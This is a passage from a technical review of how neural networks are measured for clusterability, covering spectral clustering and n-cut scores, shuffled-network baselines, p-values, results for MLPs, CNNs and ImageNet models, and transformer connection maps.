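Spectral clustering may settle on a division between layers even when a better division exists. For example, the network with five layers of two neurons from the previous section has two tracks if the weights are 0.8 within a track and 0.2 between tracks. Dividing it into tracks scores 0.4, while the best cut between layers scores 0.53. But in the second eigenvector, the five layers have the values 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1, and both neurons in a layer have the same value. Spectral clustering with k = 2 therefore returns the worse division, between layers. The third eigenvector does separate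 the tracks, but the algorithm doesn't use it unless k is at least 3. The second eigenvector would separate them only if the weights within the tracks exceeded about 0.85.

The failure at k = 2 is thus weak evidence against modularity in general, but it does count against these networks being two almost independent halves. A clean enough split would have shown up in the second eigenvector and scored well below 0.3.

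It also raises the question of whether the clusters at larger k are just finer slices by depth. The partitions that the algorithm found must split some layers internally, because they score 2 or less, while the best division of these MLPs into four blocks of consecutive layers would score about 2.5 if the surviving weights were equally large on average in every layer. But the partitions of the shuffled networks must also split some layers, and part of the score at any k may still come from depth. The table therefore supports conclusions about the difference between trained and shuffled networks, rather than about the raw n-cut.

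### Tiny clusters and discarded networks

Tiny, nearly isolated clusters can also lower the n-cut. A partition into 12 clusters scores near zero only if all 12 terms are near zero. This can happen when eleven clusters are tiny and have almost no connections to the rest of the network, because the twelfth then contains nearly all the weight and loses almost none of it. The score then doesn't measure how most of the network is organized, because most of the network is in a single cluster.

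This probably happened in the L2-regularized networks that Filan and colleagues retrained. Either the cluster sizes or a series of eigenvalues close to zero would reveal the problem immediately.

Discarding networks because of their scores is normally a serious fault, but here the discarded networks had the lowest n-cuts. Removing them made the L2 networks look less clusterable on average, which did not favour the paper's main claim. The exclusion still makes the L2 results harder to interpret. Filan and colleagues say only that the problem arose occasionally, give no cutoff or count, and describe no such filter for the shuffles. If shuffles with tiny isolated groups stayed in the comparison, the trained networks had to beat unfairly low n-cuts. Keeping every network and reporting the cluster sizes next to the n-cuts would have avoided both problems. The results for networks trained with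 dropout or without regularization are unaffected by the exclusion.

### The score of the partition found

K-means can stop at different groupings depending on where its centres start, so researchers usually run it several times from random starts and keep the grouping with the smallest squared distances between points and centres. Filan and colleagues used ten starts for most networks. They found the clustering less stable for large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and raised the number to 100. More starts reduce the noise, but k-means still minimizes these distances rather than the n-cut.

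Even a perfectly stable search can miss the best partition. In the rearranged six-neuron network, where the top input has both 0.9s and the bottom input both 0.1s, the best partition scores 0.625 and puts the two inputs in different clusters. But the second eigenvector gives both inputs the number 0 (the middle neurons get 1 and −1, and the outputs about 1.41 and −1.41), so k-means cannot separate them and returns a partition that scores 0.64.

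The loss is small here, but nobody knows how large it is in a network with thousands of neurons. A partition with a low n-cut still shows that the network divides at least that well, but a high n-cut might only mean that the search failed. Comparing a trained network with its shuffles requires the search to fall short by similar amounts in both. If the search comes closer to the optimum in trained networks, the comparison will exaggerate how clusterable they are relative to their shuffles.

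No partition can have an n-cut below the sum of the first k eigenvalues, so this sum provides a partial check. In the rearranged network, the sum is about 0.43, so the lowest possible n-cut is between 0.43 and 0.64. Filan and colleagues report n-cuts without these lower bounds, although their algorithm already computes the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues also change smoothly with the weights, so they can be used as a training target.

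### Clustering a single weight matrix

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) adapts spectral clustering to the weight matrix between two layers. This matrix forms a bipartite graph, in which edges only connect input neurons to output neurons. The method divides each entry by the square root of the product of its row and column sums. A singular value decomposition then gives pairs of vectors, one for the input neurons and one for the output neurons. The pairs with the largest singular values play the same role as the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, since each singular value σ corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1 − σ. Finally, k-means clusters the input and output neurons separately.

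A variant instead uses the edges from the previous section, which reflect how similarly training adjusts the weights. The entries of the matrix are average cosine similarities between gradients, the numbers used to change each weight during training. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The paper does not specify which pairs of gradients it compares. On a small CNN trained on CIFAR-10, this variant found somewhat better clusters than the method using the weights.

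Neither variant found a division much better than a random one. On CIFAR-10, C, the share of squared weight inside clusters, was about 0.6 for two clusters, compared with 0.5 for a random division. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, it was also 0.60 for two clusters, but only 0.24 for four, 0.16 for six and 0.12 for eight. The last three are slightly below the chance levels of 0.25, 0.167 and 0.125. The paper concludes that ordinary training produces highly entangled clusters.

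Scores below chance are also a reason to doubt the search. K-means runs separately on each side, so its numbering of the clusters is arbitrary, and input cluster 1 may belong with output cluster 2. The published algorithm includes no step to match them. In the first matrix of the two-track network, the method separates the tracks perfectly on both sides, yet C is 0.99 if the numbers match and 0.01 if they do not. The algorithm also does not mention taking absolute values, although positive and negative weights can cancel in the row and column totals it divides by. Unequal cluster sizes change the chance level, so they might also explain some of the low scores. The low values of C therefore show that this procedure found no good division of Pythia-70m, but one may still exist.

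## Choosing the random networks to compare with

The meaning of "more clusterable than random" depends on how the random networks are made. Filan and colleagues compared their trained networks with three kinds of random network. Each kind shares different properties with the trained network, so a trained network can look unusually clusterable compared with one kind but not another.

### Three kinds of random network

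| Random network | What it shares with the trained network | What a lower n-cut in the trained network shows |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The architecture | Training and pruning made the network more clusterable, by whatever means |
| Shuffle of all the weights in each layer | The architecture and each layer's weight values, including the number of zeros | The arrangement of the weights contributes |
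| Shuffle of only the non-zero weights in each layer | All of the above, and which neurons connect to which | The placement of strong and weak weights among the existing connections contributes |

Filan and colleagues call the n-cut "absolute clusterability" and the comparison with shuffles "relative clusterability". To judge absolute clusterability, they scored 100 untrained networks of each architecture, again with 12 clusters. Small CNNs scored between 10.90 and 10.95, and VGGs (a deeper type of CNN) between 8.45 and 8.63. An n-cut of 8.5 would therefore be normal for an untrained VGG but low for an MLP, since untrained MLPs score above 10.

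Untrained networks are a weak comparison for pruned ones, because setting 90 percent of the weights to zero lowers the n-cut wherever the zeros are. Pruned MLPs trained on MNIST without dropout had an average n-cut of 8.88, about 1.4 below untrained networks. When their weights were shuffled, the average was 9.18, so nearly four-fifths of the drop came from the weight values alone and the remaining 0.3 came from how training arranged them.

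Filan and colleagues usually made 50 shuffled versions of each network. For a CNN, they first built the graph and then shuffled the edge weights between each pair of layers. This moves each filter slice to a random pair of channels without changing its contents.

### Wiring and connection strength

A pruned network might be clusterable simply because of which connections survived pruning, whatever their strengths. The third comparison tests this by keeping every surviving connection in place and shuffling the strengths among them.

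Filan and colleagues showed results for a few representative pruned networks. The trained networks were more clusterable than these topology-preserving shuffles, which were more clusterable than ordinary shuffles. The researchers concluded that pruning removes the right weights to promote clusterability, and that the strengths of the remaining weights also contribute.

The table shows averages over ten pruned networks per condition, with four clusters. The appendix of *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* gives the results for every network, which are less uniform.

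| Training | Trained networks | Topology-preserving shuffles | Ordinary shuffles | Networks that beat all their topology-preserving shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.000 | 2.068 | 2.042 | 7 |
| MNIST, dropout | 1.840 | 1.905 | 2.037 | 9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.880 | 1.943 | 1.993 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 1.726 | 1.794 | 2.015 | 7 |

The evidence that connection strengths matter is fairly good. All 40 trained networks scored below the average of their topology-preserving shuffles (lower is better). But for each network trained on Fashion-MNIST without dropout, between 3 and 25 percent of these shuffles did at least as well as the network itself.

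The claim about wiring depends on dropout. With dropout, the topology-preserving shuffles had a lower average n-cut than the ordinary ones for all 20 networks, and the wiring accounts for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the trained networks' advantage. Without dropout on MNIST, the topology-preserving shuffles were less clusterable than the ordinary ones for nine of the ten networks. Pruning had left those networks with slightly worse wiring than chance, so their advantage came entirely from the connection strengths.

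On CIFAR-10, whether a network looks unusually clusterable can depend on which random networks it is compared with. One pruned network trained without dropout scored 1.833. Its ordinary shuffles averaged 1.997 and none scored as low, but about half of its topology-preserving shuffles did. Of the ten pruned networks trained with dropout, nine scored lower than all their ordinary shuffles, but only two scored lower than all their topology-preserving ones.

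*Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) lists a random model for brain networks that keeps every connection in place and gives them all the same weight. A further comparison could apply this model to a pruned network to show how clusterable the surviving connections are when their original weights are ignored.

### P-values and Z-scores

Two statistics summarize how a network compares with its shuffles. The p-value is based on rank:

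p = (1 + number of shuffles with an n-cut at least as low) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If its weights were arranged no differently from those of a shuffled network, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the 51 networks, so its chance of ranking first would be 1/51. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* describes the same procedure for data whose random distribution nobody can calculate.

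With 50 shuffles, p therefore cannot fall below 1/51, or about 0.02. A network that scores just below its lowest-scoring shuffle gets the same p-value as one that scores far below all of them. More shuffles lower this limit, to about 0.01 with 100 and 0.003 with 320. Repeated training runs also strengthen the evidence. If five independently trained networks each beat all 50 of their shuffles, that result would occur by chance about once in 345 million attempts.

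Fifty shuffles also give an imprecise p-value when the result is less clear-cut. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, which uses the same formula for protein structures, calculates that about 1,900 random permutations are needed to estimate a p-value near 0.05 with a standard error of 0.005. With 50, the standard error is about 0.03.

The preprint *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports 320 shuffles per network, so the p-values in its appendix could be 1/321, 2/321, 3/321 and so on. But they are all 1/321, 11/321, 21/321 or another step of ten. This would happen if the researchers had drawn 32 shuffles and counted each one ten times. The paper doesn't mention this, so it is an inference from the numbers. If it is right, the lowest p-value those tables can support is 1/33, or about 0.03, instead of 1/321, or about 0.003.

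The Z-score is the trained network's n-cut minus the mean n-cut of its shuffles, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffles' n-cuts. Unlike the p-value, it has no lower limit, but it depends as much on how widely the shuffles' n-cuts vary as on how far the network's n-cut is from their mean.

For example, suppose the shuffles of network A have an average n-cut of 9.00 with a standard deviation of 0.001, and A scores 8.99. Its Z-score is −10. The shuffles of network B also average 9.00, but with a standard deviation of 0.5, and B scores 8.00, so its Z-score is −2. With 12 clusters, an n-cut of 9.00 means that on average 75 percent of a cluster's weight leaves it. The figure is 74.9 percent for A and 66.7 percent for B. A's result is more certain, but only B is noticeably more clusterable than its shuffles.

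In real networks too, a Z-score far from zero doesn't always mean a large difference in score. Among the ImageNet networks that Filan and colleagues tested, ResNet-50 scored 4.125 and its shuffles scored 4.185 ± 0.001. The difference was 1.4 percent, but the Z-score was about −60. ResNet-18 differed from its shuffles by 7 percent, but its Z-score was only about −2.

Converting a Z-score into a probability is also unsafe, because it assumes a bell-shaped distribution. For some unpruned networks, the distribution of the shuffles' n-cuts had two peaks or a long tail of high values, which the researchers could not explain. Reporting the n-cut, the average and spread of the shuffles' n-cuts, and the p-value together is therefore most informative.

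### What else a shuffle destroys

Ideally, a shuffle would only break up any groups in the network, but it also evens out the total weight of each neuron's connections. In a trained network, some neurons may have many strong connections while others have a few weak ones. A shuffle randomly reassigns the layer's weights, so neurons in the same layer end up with similar totals. *Prominence and control*, a 2008 paper on weighted networks, makes the same point about global reshuffling.

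Pruning makes the problem worse. Each input pixel of the MNIST networks starts with 256 outgoing weights. If 90 percent of the layer's weights are zero and their positions are random, the chance that a given pixel loses all its connections is 0.9²⁵⁶, or about two in a trillion. So virtually every pixel is connected in a shuffle. If the trained network has disconnected pixels, which the graph omits, the shuffles contain more neurons than the trained network.

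The six-neuron network with two tracks shows how much the totals can matter. Only two of the six arrangements of its first-layer weights score as low as 0.2, so the original network looks more clusterable than most of its shuffles. But those two are the only arrangements that give every neuron the same total weight as before, so the original is no more clusterable than random networks that preserve the totals. This example is extreme, because fixing the totals leaves far fewer possible arrangements in such a small network than in a matrix with 65,536 weights.

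Network scientists often use comparisons that do preserve such totals. The usual one is the configuration model, the random baseline in the formula for modularity Q. According to *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021), this baseline keeps two nodes from being grouped together merely because both have many connections.

A high or rising Q doesn't show that a network is more modular than a random one, since a search can find partitions with a positive Q even in random networks. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024) reports that Q rose during training in recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into each other, including some trained with L1 regularization. Comparing these networks with random ones would also require Q scores for the random networks.

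Preserving both the individual weights and each node's total weight is harder. Ansmann and Lehnertz, in *Constrained randomisation of weighted networks* (2012), used separate random networks, one kind with the original totals and another with the original weights. Rubinov and Sporns's method in *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks* (2011) keeps the original weights and approximately preserves the totals. It first rewires the network without changing each node's number of connections. It then assigns the original weights to the new connections one at a time, matching large weights to pairs of nodes that are still far below their totals.

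Evidence from brain networks suggests that such details can change a result considerably. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) compared real brain wiring with three kinds of random network to test whether the wiring affects how well a simulated network performs. It then measured how much of each apparent effect came from moving weights around on unchanged wiring. The share was 40 percent for the comparison that preserved only each node's number of connections, and 77 and 79 percent for the two that also tried to match each node's total weight. One of these two, a quick one-pass method, matched the totals only loosely and introduced a new distortion, because it linked large weights to high-total nodes far more strongly than real brains do.

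The Berkeley team's 2021 paper does not test whether preserving the totals would change the conclusion about trained neural networks, and Filan's 2024 dissertation repeats the three original comparisons without adding such a test. The closest substitute is the topology-preserving shuffle, which keeps each neuron's number of connections the same. Most of the pruned MNIST networks had lower n-cuts than all of their shuffled versions, so differences in the number of connections cannot fully explain their low n-cuts. Differences in average strength still could, because this shuffle evens them out. The shuffle is also too strict in one respect, because it preserves any groups already present in the wiring.

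For unpruned networks, even this partial evidence is missing. Almost none of their weights are exactly zero, so the two kinds of shuffle are practically the same.

A good test would need to be adapted to neural networks. Its random networks should have connections only between adjacent layers, which the existing shuffles ensure and the standard configuration model does not. They should also preserve each neuron's total incoming and total outgoing weight separately. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes these totals without changing what the network computes, so the researcher should first put all neurons on a common scale. Otherwise the test would preserve partly arbitrary differences between neurons.

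### The L1 anomaly

The most puzzling results in Filan and colleagues' paper come from L1 regularization. Five pruned MLPs trained on MNIST with L1 had an average n-cut of 10.06, while random shuffles of their weights averaged 2.72. These values would mean that 84 percent of an average cluster's weight leaves it in the trained networks, compared with 23 percent in the shuffled ones. The trained networks worked normally, with a test accuracy of 98 percent.

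This gap does not by itself show that L1 makes networks far less modular than chance, because the shuffles' score of 2.72 is at least as strange as the networks' score. Shuffles of the pruned MNIST networks trained without L1 or L2 averaged about 9.2, so the 2.72 also needs explaining. Before pruning, the gap was smaller, with the L1 networks at 9.06 and their shuffles at 6.50. Pruning therefore raised the networks' score and lowered that of their shuffles.

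The paper does not explain the anomaly and says only that L1 and L2 have irregular effects. The most plausible explanation, still a conjecture, is that the shuffled networks contain small, nearly separate groups of neurons. L1 may leave each layer with a few strong weights and many negligible ones. Suppose about 6,550 weights survive between each hidden layer of 256 neurons and the next, of which 100 equal 1 and the rest equal 0.001. A shuffle places the strong weights at random, so about 20 of the 100 will join two neurons that have no other strong connection. Only about 5 percent of each such pair's weight goes to other neurons. If the search makes eleven of these pairs into clusters and puts all other neurons in the twelfth, the n-cut is only about 0.5.

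Training would tend to remove strong weights into neurons that pass almost nothing on, because these weights add to the L1 penalty without reducing the error. The strong weights that remain should therefore form connected paths from the inputs to the outputs. The low score of the shuffled networks would then come from fragments with no computational use, so it would not be a sensible standard for the trained network.

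The trained networks' high score might have a separate cause. If L1 concentrates the weight in a small number of neurons that all connect strongly to each other, no partition can separate them without a high n-cut. Alternatively, the search for a good partition may have failed. A cluster whose neurons all belong to one layer has no internal edges, so it adds 1 to the n-cut, and ten such clusters would produce a score of about 10. We can't tell from the published averages which of these happened.

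Blank pixels may also contribute to the gap. The error doesn't depend on the weights from pixels that are always black, so the L1 penalty drives these weights towards zero. A shuffle then moves strong weights onto these pixels. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because small CNNs trained on MNIST with L1 and pruning have a similar gap (9.31 against 3.05), and their graphs leave out the input layer.

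L1 regularization alone doesn't cause the anomaly either. VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 with no regularization or pruning scored 8.19 against 3.82 for their shuffles, so they were less clusterable than their shuffles. Pruned L1 networks that learned to calculate polynomials were more clusterable than their shuffles, scoring 6.67 against 8.47. The cause of the anomaly must also depend on the task and architecture.

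The cluster sizes would show whether the shuffled networks had fragmented, and the sum of the first 12 eigenvalues would show whether a much better partition of the trained networks could exist. Shuffles that preserved each neuron's weight totals would test whether the gap comes from spreading strong weights over neurons that had hardly any. Without these checks, the L1 results are poor evidence that the networks are less modular than chance.

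## What the measurements found

In 2021, Filan and colleagues scored four groups of image classifiers: MLPs, small CNNs, a mid-sized VGG, and six large ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained and published. For each setting in the first three groups, they trained five networks, scored each one just before pruning and again at the end, and compared each score with those of 50 shuffled versions of the network. They used 100 shuffles for each ImageNet network. They also ran tests on purpose-built datasets, which bear on the causes of clusterability more than on how common it is.

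### Reading the scores

All these measurements used 12 clusters, so a random division scores about 11. At that score, an average cluster has about 92 percent (11/12) of its weight on connections to other clusters. An untrained MLP scores about 10.3, or 86 percent.

By this standard, a fall from 11 to 8 is large, because the share of an average cluster's weight that stays inside the cluster rises from a twelfth to a third. Ordinary training did not bring the average MLP down to 8 on either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, even with pruning and dropout. But a network that scores 8 is still far from a set of separate parts, because two-thirds of a typical cluster's weight connects it to the rest of the network. Some or all of the fall may also come from pruning or from the architecture, so the network's score needs to be compared with those of shuffled versions of the same network.

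The table gives the average n-cut of five trained networks, then the average for their shuffles, and in brackets how many of the five had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their own shuffles. It omits L1 regularization, whose anomalous results the previous section discussed.

| Network and data | Regularization | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | None | 10.02, 10.17 (5) | 8.88, 9.18 (5) |
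| | Dropout | 9.97, 10.30 (5) | 8.35, 9.25 (5) |
| | L2 | 9.64, 9.39 (1) | 8.34, 8.60 (3) |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | None | 9.88, 10.08 (5) | 8.69, 9.03 (5) |
| | Dropout | 9.70, 10.05 (5) | 8.11, 9.13 (5) |
| | L2 | 9.47, 9.19 (0) | 8.52, 8.75 (3) |
| Small CNN, MNIST | None | 10.69, 10.67 (0) | 10.46, 10.03 (0) |
| | Dropout | 10.69, 10.70 (0) | 10.27, 10.07 (0) |
| | L2 | 8.05, 10.25 (5) | 10.75, 9.76 (0) |
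| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | None | 10.64, 10.67 (1) | 10.38, 10.06 (0) |
| | Dropout | 10.62, 10.65 (2) | 9.97, 9.95 (0) |
| | L2 | 9.30, 10.58 (5) | 10.45, 9.98 (0) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | None | 8.19, 3.82 (0) | 8.13, 3.60 (0) |
| | Dropout | 8.84, 8.28 (0) | 6.34, 7.98 (5) |
| | L2 | 8.55, 2.10 (0) | 8.70, 1.73 (0) |
| | Dropout and L2 | 8.36, 8.25 (1) | 6.14, 7.99 (4) |

### Fully connected networks

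The MLPs gave the most consistent results. Each of the 20 networks trained without L1 or L2 regularization had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles, both before and after pruning. An MLP can therefore be more clusterable than chance without pruning, although the title of the 2020 preprint mentions pruning.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the network was trained. On MNIST, ordinary training lowers the share of weight that leaves an average cluster from about 86 to 84 percent, and shuffling the trained weights raises it by only about one percentage point. With pruning, the share is 74 percent, compared with 77 percent after shuffling. With both pruning and dropout, it is 70 percent, and shuffling again brings it to 77 percent. Fashion-MNIST shows the same pattern, with a gap of eight to nine points between trained and shuffled weights when both pruning and dropout are used.

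Dropout hardly changes the average n-cut of networks with shuffled weights, which is 9.18 without dropout and 9.25 with it. The lower n-cut of pruned networks trained with dropout therefore cannot come from the values of their weights and must come from which neurons the strong weights connect.

None of this reduced accuracy much. The MNIST networks all classified about 98 percent of the test images correctly, and the Fashion-MNIST networks between 87 and 89 percent.

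L2 regularization made the results inconsistent. Before pruning, the L2 networks were on average less clusterable than their shuffled versions, and only one of ten was more clusterable than all of its shuffles. After pruning, six of ten were. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks when the n-cut came out near zero, so these counts are less reliable than the others.

### Convolutional networks

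Most of the small CNNs, which had three convolutional layers of 64 channels each, were no more clusterable than their shuffles. Of the 20 trained without L1 or L2 regularization, only three were more clusterable than all their shuffles before pruning, and none were afterwards.

Pruning raised the absolute clusterability of these small CNNs but lowered their clusterability relative to shuffled networks. An untrained small CNN has an n-cut of about 10.9, and the pruned MNIST networks without regularization had a lower n-cut of 10.46, which means they were easier to divide. But shuffling their weights, most of which were zero, gave an n-cut of 10.03. The arrangement that training produced therefore made the networks harder to divide than a random arrangement of the same weights.

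The unpruned CNNs trained with L2 are the exception. All ten were more clusterable than all their shuffles, and on MNIST 67 percent of an average cluster's weight left it, compared with 85 percent in the shuffles. After pruning, the same networks were less clusterable than their shuffles, although their accuracy had not changed. Filan and colleagues do not explain the reversal. L2 may have produced a few small, nearly disconnected groups of channels, as it apparently did in some MLPs. Pruning could then have cut their last connections, and the graph leaves out disconnected channels. Without the cluster sizes this is a guess, and the low scores before pruning are weak evidence that most of the network was modular.

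The VGG networks used a version of a well-known 16-layer design, with dropout rates set separately for each layer. They were clearly more clusterable than their shuffles only when trained with both dropout and pruning. Nine of the ten networks trained that way were more clusterable than all their shuffles. In the pruned networks regularized with dropout alone, 53 percent of an average cluster's connection weight went to other clusters, compared with 66 percent in the shuffles. With both dropout and L2, the gap was slightly wider, at 51 percent compared with 67. The only larger gap in the table was for unpruned CNNs trained on MNIST with L2.

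Before pruning, the VGGs trained with dropout were slightly less clusterable than their shuffles. Those trained with no regularization or with L2 alone had far higher n-cuts than their shuffles, both before and after pruning. The shuffles' n-cuts are suspiciously low, as they were for L1, and probably reflect small fragments more than organized structure.

Filan and colleagues point out that dropout, but not pruning, was standard practice for such networks. The VGG result therefore applies to a training procedure that few people would have followed in full.

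### Networks trained on ImageNet

The six ImageNet networks were much larger and had not been pruned for the study. Five of them scored lower than all 100 of their shuffled versions, and the sixth, Inception-V3, scored lower than 99 of its 100.

| Network | n-cut | Average of shuffles | Weight leaving an average cluster | Same share in shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
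| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

This is the study's best evidence that the effect extends beyond toy networks, but the effect is tiny in half of the networks. In ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, shuffling the weights changes the share that leaves a cluster by half a percentage point or less. Each row describes a single trained network, so the table can't show how much the scores would vary across training runs of the same design.

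Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut in the first column, which taken alone would make it the most modular network. Filan and colleagues attribute this to its modular architecture, in which several branches process the same input in parallel. Shuffled versions of the network have almost as low an n-cut, which supports an architectural explanation.

Depth probably contributes as well. If a plain chain of 48 layers has equal total weight between each pair of neighbouring layers, cutting it into 12 blocks of four consecutive layers gives an n-cut of about 2.8, even with random weights. VGG-16 cannot lower its n-cut much this way because it has only 13 convolutional layers. Twelve blocks would average barely more than one layer each, and a single-layer cluster has all its connections cut. The n-cuts of the three ResNets fall with depth, as expected if depth contributes, although their skip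 connections make them more complicated than a chain.

The narrow spread of the shuffles' scores also hints that the search mostly returned blocks of consecutive layers. A division into such blocks gets the same n-cut in every shuffle, so the scores would barely differ, and for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 their standard deviation is only 0.001. The trained networks scored slightly lower than the shuffles, so they have some additional structure. But most of what the n-cut of 4.125 measures in ResNet-50 may be depth, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has 12 parts that each keep two-thirds of their weight and work in parallel.

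The evidence is more convincing for VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, which have gaps of three to five points. Unlike these two VGGs, the VGG trained on CIFAR-10 needed pruning before it was reliably more clusterable than its shuffled versions. The study doesn't establish whether the larger dataset, the larger networks or some detail of the training caused the difference.

### The networks that did not fit

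Filan and colleagues concluded that MLPs trained on image classification without L1 or L2 regularization are reliably more clusterable than 98 percent of their shuffles, but their MLP experiments with real images used only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-10 results in the superseded preprint contradict the general claim. Without dropout, only one of ten pruned networks was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs.

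*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* used four clusters for its main results, so its scores are not on the same scale. The CIFAR-10 networks averaged 2.06 and their shuffles 2.00, which means that about half of an average cluster's weight leaves it in both cases. The CIFAR-10 networks' scores had a standard deviation of 0.14, four times that of the MNIST networks, so some were well below the shuffles and more were well above. Even with more clusters, few networks beat all their shuffles (one of ten with seven clusters and two of ten with ten clusters).

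These networks were also poor classifiers, labelling 65 percent of the training images correctly but only 42 percent of the test images. The researchers had shrunk the photographs to 28 by 28 pixels and removed the colour to fit the same network. With a low dropout rate of 0.2, test accuracy was still 42 percent, yet nine of the ten networks beat all their shuffles and the average n-cut fell to 1.84. This weakens the argument that a network which has not properly learned a task is a bad place to look for the structure that learning produces. Training method seems to matter more here than how well the network performs.

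In the 2020 and 2021 results, pruned networks trained with dropout were usually more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves, though the small CNNs were the clear exception. Without dropout, the result varied with the architecture and the data.

### More clusterable than random, and still enmeshed

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) describes ordinarily trained networks as "highly enmeshed" because C, the share of squared weight inside clusters, was only slightly above chance. With two clusters, C was about 0.6 in both the CIFAR-10 network and Pythia-70m, compared with 0.5 for a random division. With more clusters, C in Pythia-70m stayed close to the chance level.

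A trained network can be both "more clusterable than random" and "highly enmeshed". The first phrase compares the network with shuffled versions of itself, and the second refers only to how much of its weight crosses between clusters. For example, a pruned MNIST network trained with dropout is more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled versions, yet 70 percent of an average cluster's weight goes to other clusters.

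The comparison with shuffled networks is the relevant test of whether training organizes a network. An analyst who hopes to study one cluster and ignore the rest needs to know how much of the connection weight runs between clusters. By that measure, none of the ordinarily trained networks comes close to dividing into separate clusters.

The two studies' numbers are not directly comparable. C is calculated from squared weights, one weight matrix at a time, while the n-cut covers the whole network and can be lowered by cutting between early and late layers, which a single matrix does not have. This reduction is large. For four clusters, a random division loses 75 percent of each cluster's weight, but the preprint's untrained MLPs lost only 58 to 61 percent once the search had chosen the clusters.

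The chance level of 1/k is also too low a baseline, because it applies to a division chosen at random, while the reported scores come from a search for a good one. For example, suppose a layer has normally distributed random weights and 64 inputs, the size of the CNN's last hidden layers. The inputs are split arbitrarily into two equal groups, and each output neuron is assigned to the group whose weights into it have the larger sum of squares. This rule gives a C of about 0.57, and a better search would score higher. A C of 0.6 may therefore be no better than a random matrix of that size would achieve.

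Such lucky divisions are less likely in larger matrices, so they are a weaker explanation for Pythia-70m's score of 0.60. Unequal clusters could still produce that score. If one cluster contains 72 percent of the neurons on each side of the matrix and the other contains 28 percent, a matrix of uniform weights scores 0.60. Shuffling the matrix, repeating the search and reporting the cluster sizes would show whether Pythia-70m has any such structure. The paper supports the claim that these networks are enmeshed, but because it compares its scores only with 1/k, it doesn't show whether they are more clusterable than their shuffles.

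### What the residual stream does to the graph

Pythia-70m is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and transformers do not fit the graph that Filan and colleagues used. In an MLP, a neuron connects only to neurons in adjacent layers, and a single weight describes each connection. In a transformer, each component reads from the residual stream, a list of numbers that passes from the first layer to the last, and adds its result back. A neuron in the second layer can therefore directly influence neurons in every later layer, and no single weight specifies how strongly it does so.

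Both obvious ways to draw the graph have problems. One is to take the weight matrices as they are and treat each number in the residual stream as a node, but these numbers are not neurons. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, avoid that term for this reason and describe them as bookkeeping channels of a shared workspace. The same problem affects the Pythia-70m scores. The matrices that *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* examined in language models carry information between the stream and a layer's neurons, so one side of each matrix consists of stream coordinates. Their low clusterability is weak evidence about how neurons connect to other neurons.

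The alternative is to work out the connection between each pair of components from the directions in which they write and read. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, did this for seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and three Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. If a component writes through a matrix W and a later one reads through a matrix R, the strength of their connection is

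‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. For two neurons, each of which writes or reads in a single direction, it is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the directions were random, the square of the result would average 1/d, where d is the length of the stream. GPT-2 small has a stream of 768 numbers, so a typical chance value is about 0.04.

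The formula divides by the size of both matrices, so rescaling a component cannot change its measured connections. As a result, a component that writes very weakly counts as much as one that writes strongly. The map also shows which connections the weights allow, and only some of them may be active on a given text.

The graph is very dense because every layer can reach all later ones. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons and about 620 million pairs of neurons in different layers, six times as many as if only adjacent layers were connected. Most of these pairs have strengths at the chance level, but Wang found 140,927 with a strength of at least 0.2, where chance would produce about 14. Pairs with a strength of 0.5 or more also tend to be active together on ordinary text, with a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

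These strong connections are real, but they would hardly affect an n-cut of the whole graph. If all the other pairs are at the chance level, the 140,927 strong ones hold less than 1 percent of the total edge weight, and the rest would look much the same in an untrained network. Any measurement of clusterability on such a graph therefore depends on which weak edges one discards, a problem that barely arises for a pruned MLP.

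### Communities of attention heads

The results differ for attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Each head selects positions by matching queries against keys, then copies values from them. An earlier head can influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. In a randomly initialized model, 2 to 3 percent of head pairs lie more than two standard deviations above chance, and about as many lie that far below. In the trained models, between 70 and 89 percent of pairs lie that far above or below chance.

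Many of these pairs are less connected than chance would predict, because the later head reads from directions in which the earlier head writes little. This is usual for value connections. In GPT-2 small, 65 percent of pairs are below chance and 25 percent are above. In two Pythia models with public training checkpoints, strong connections appeared within the first thousand steps. Below-chance connections appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000, and the effect kept growing.

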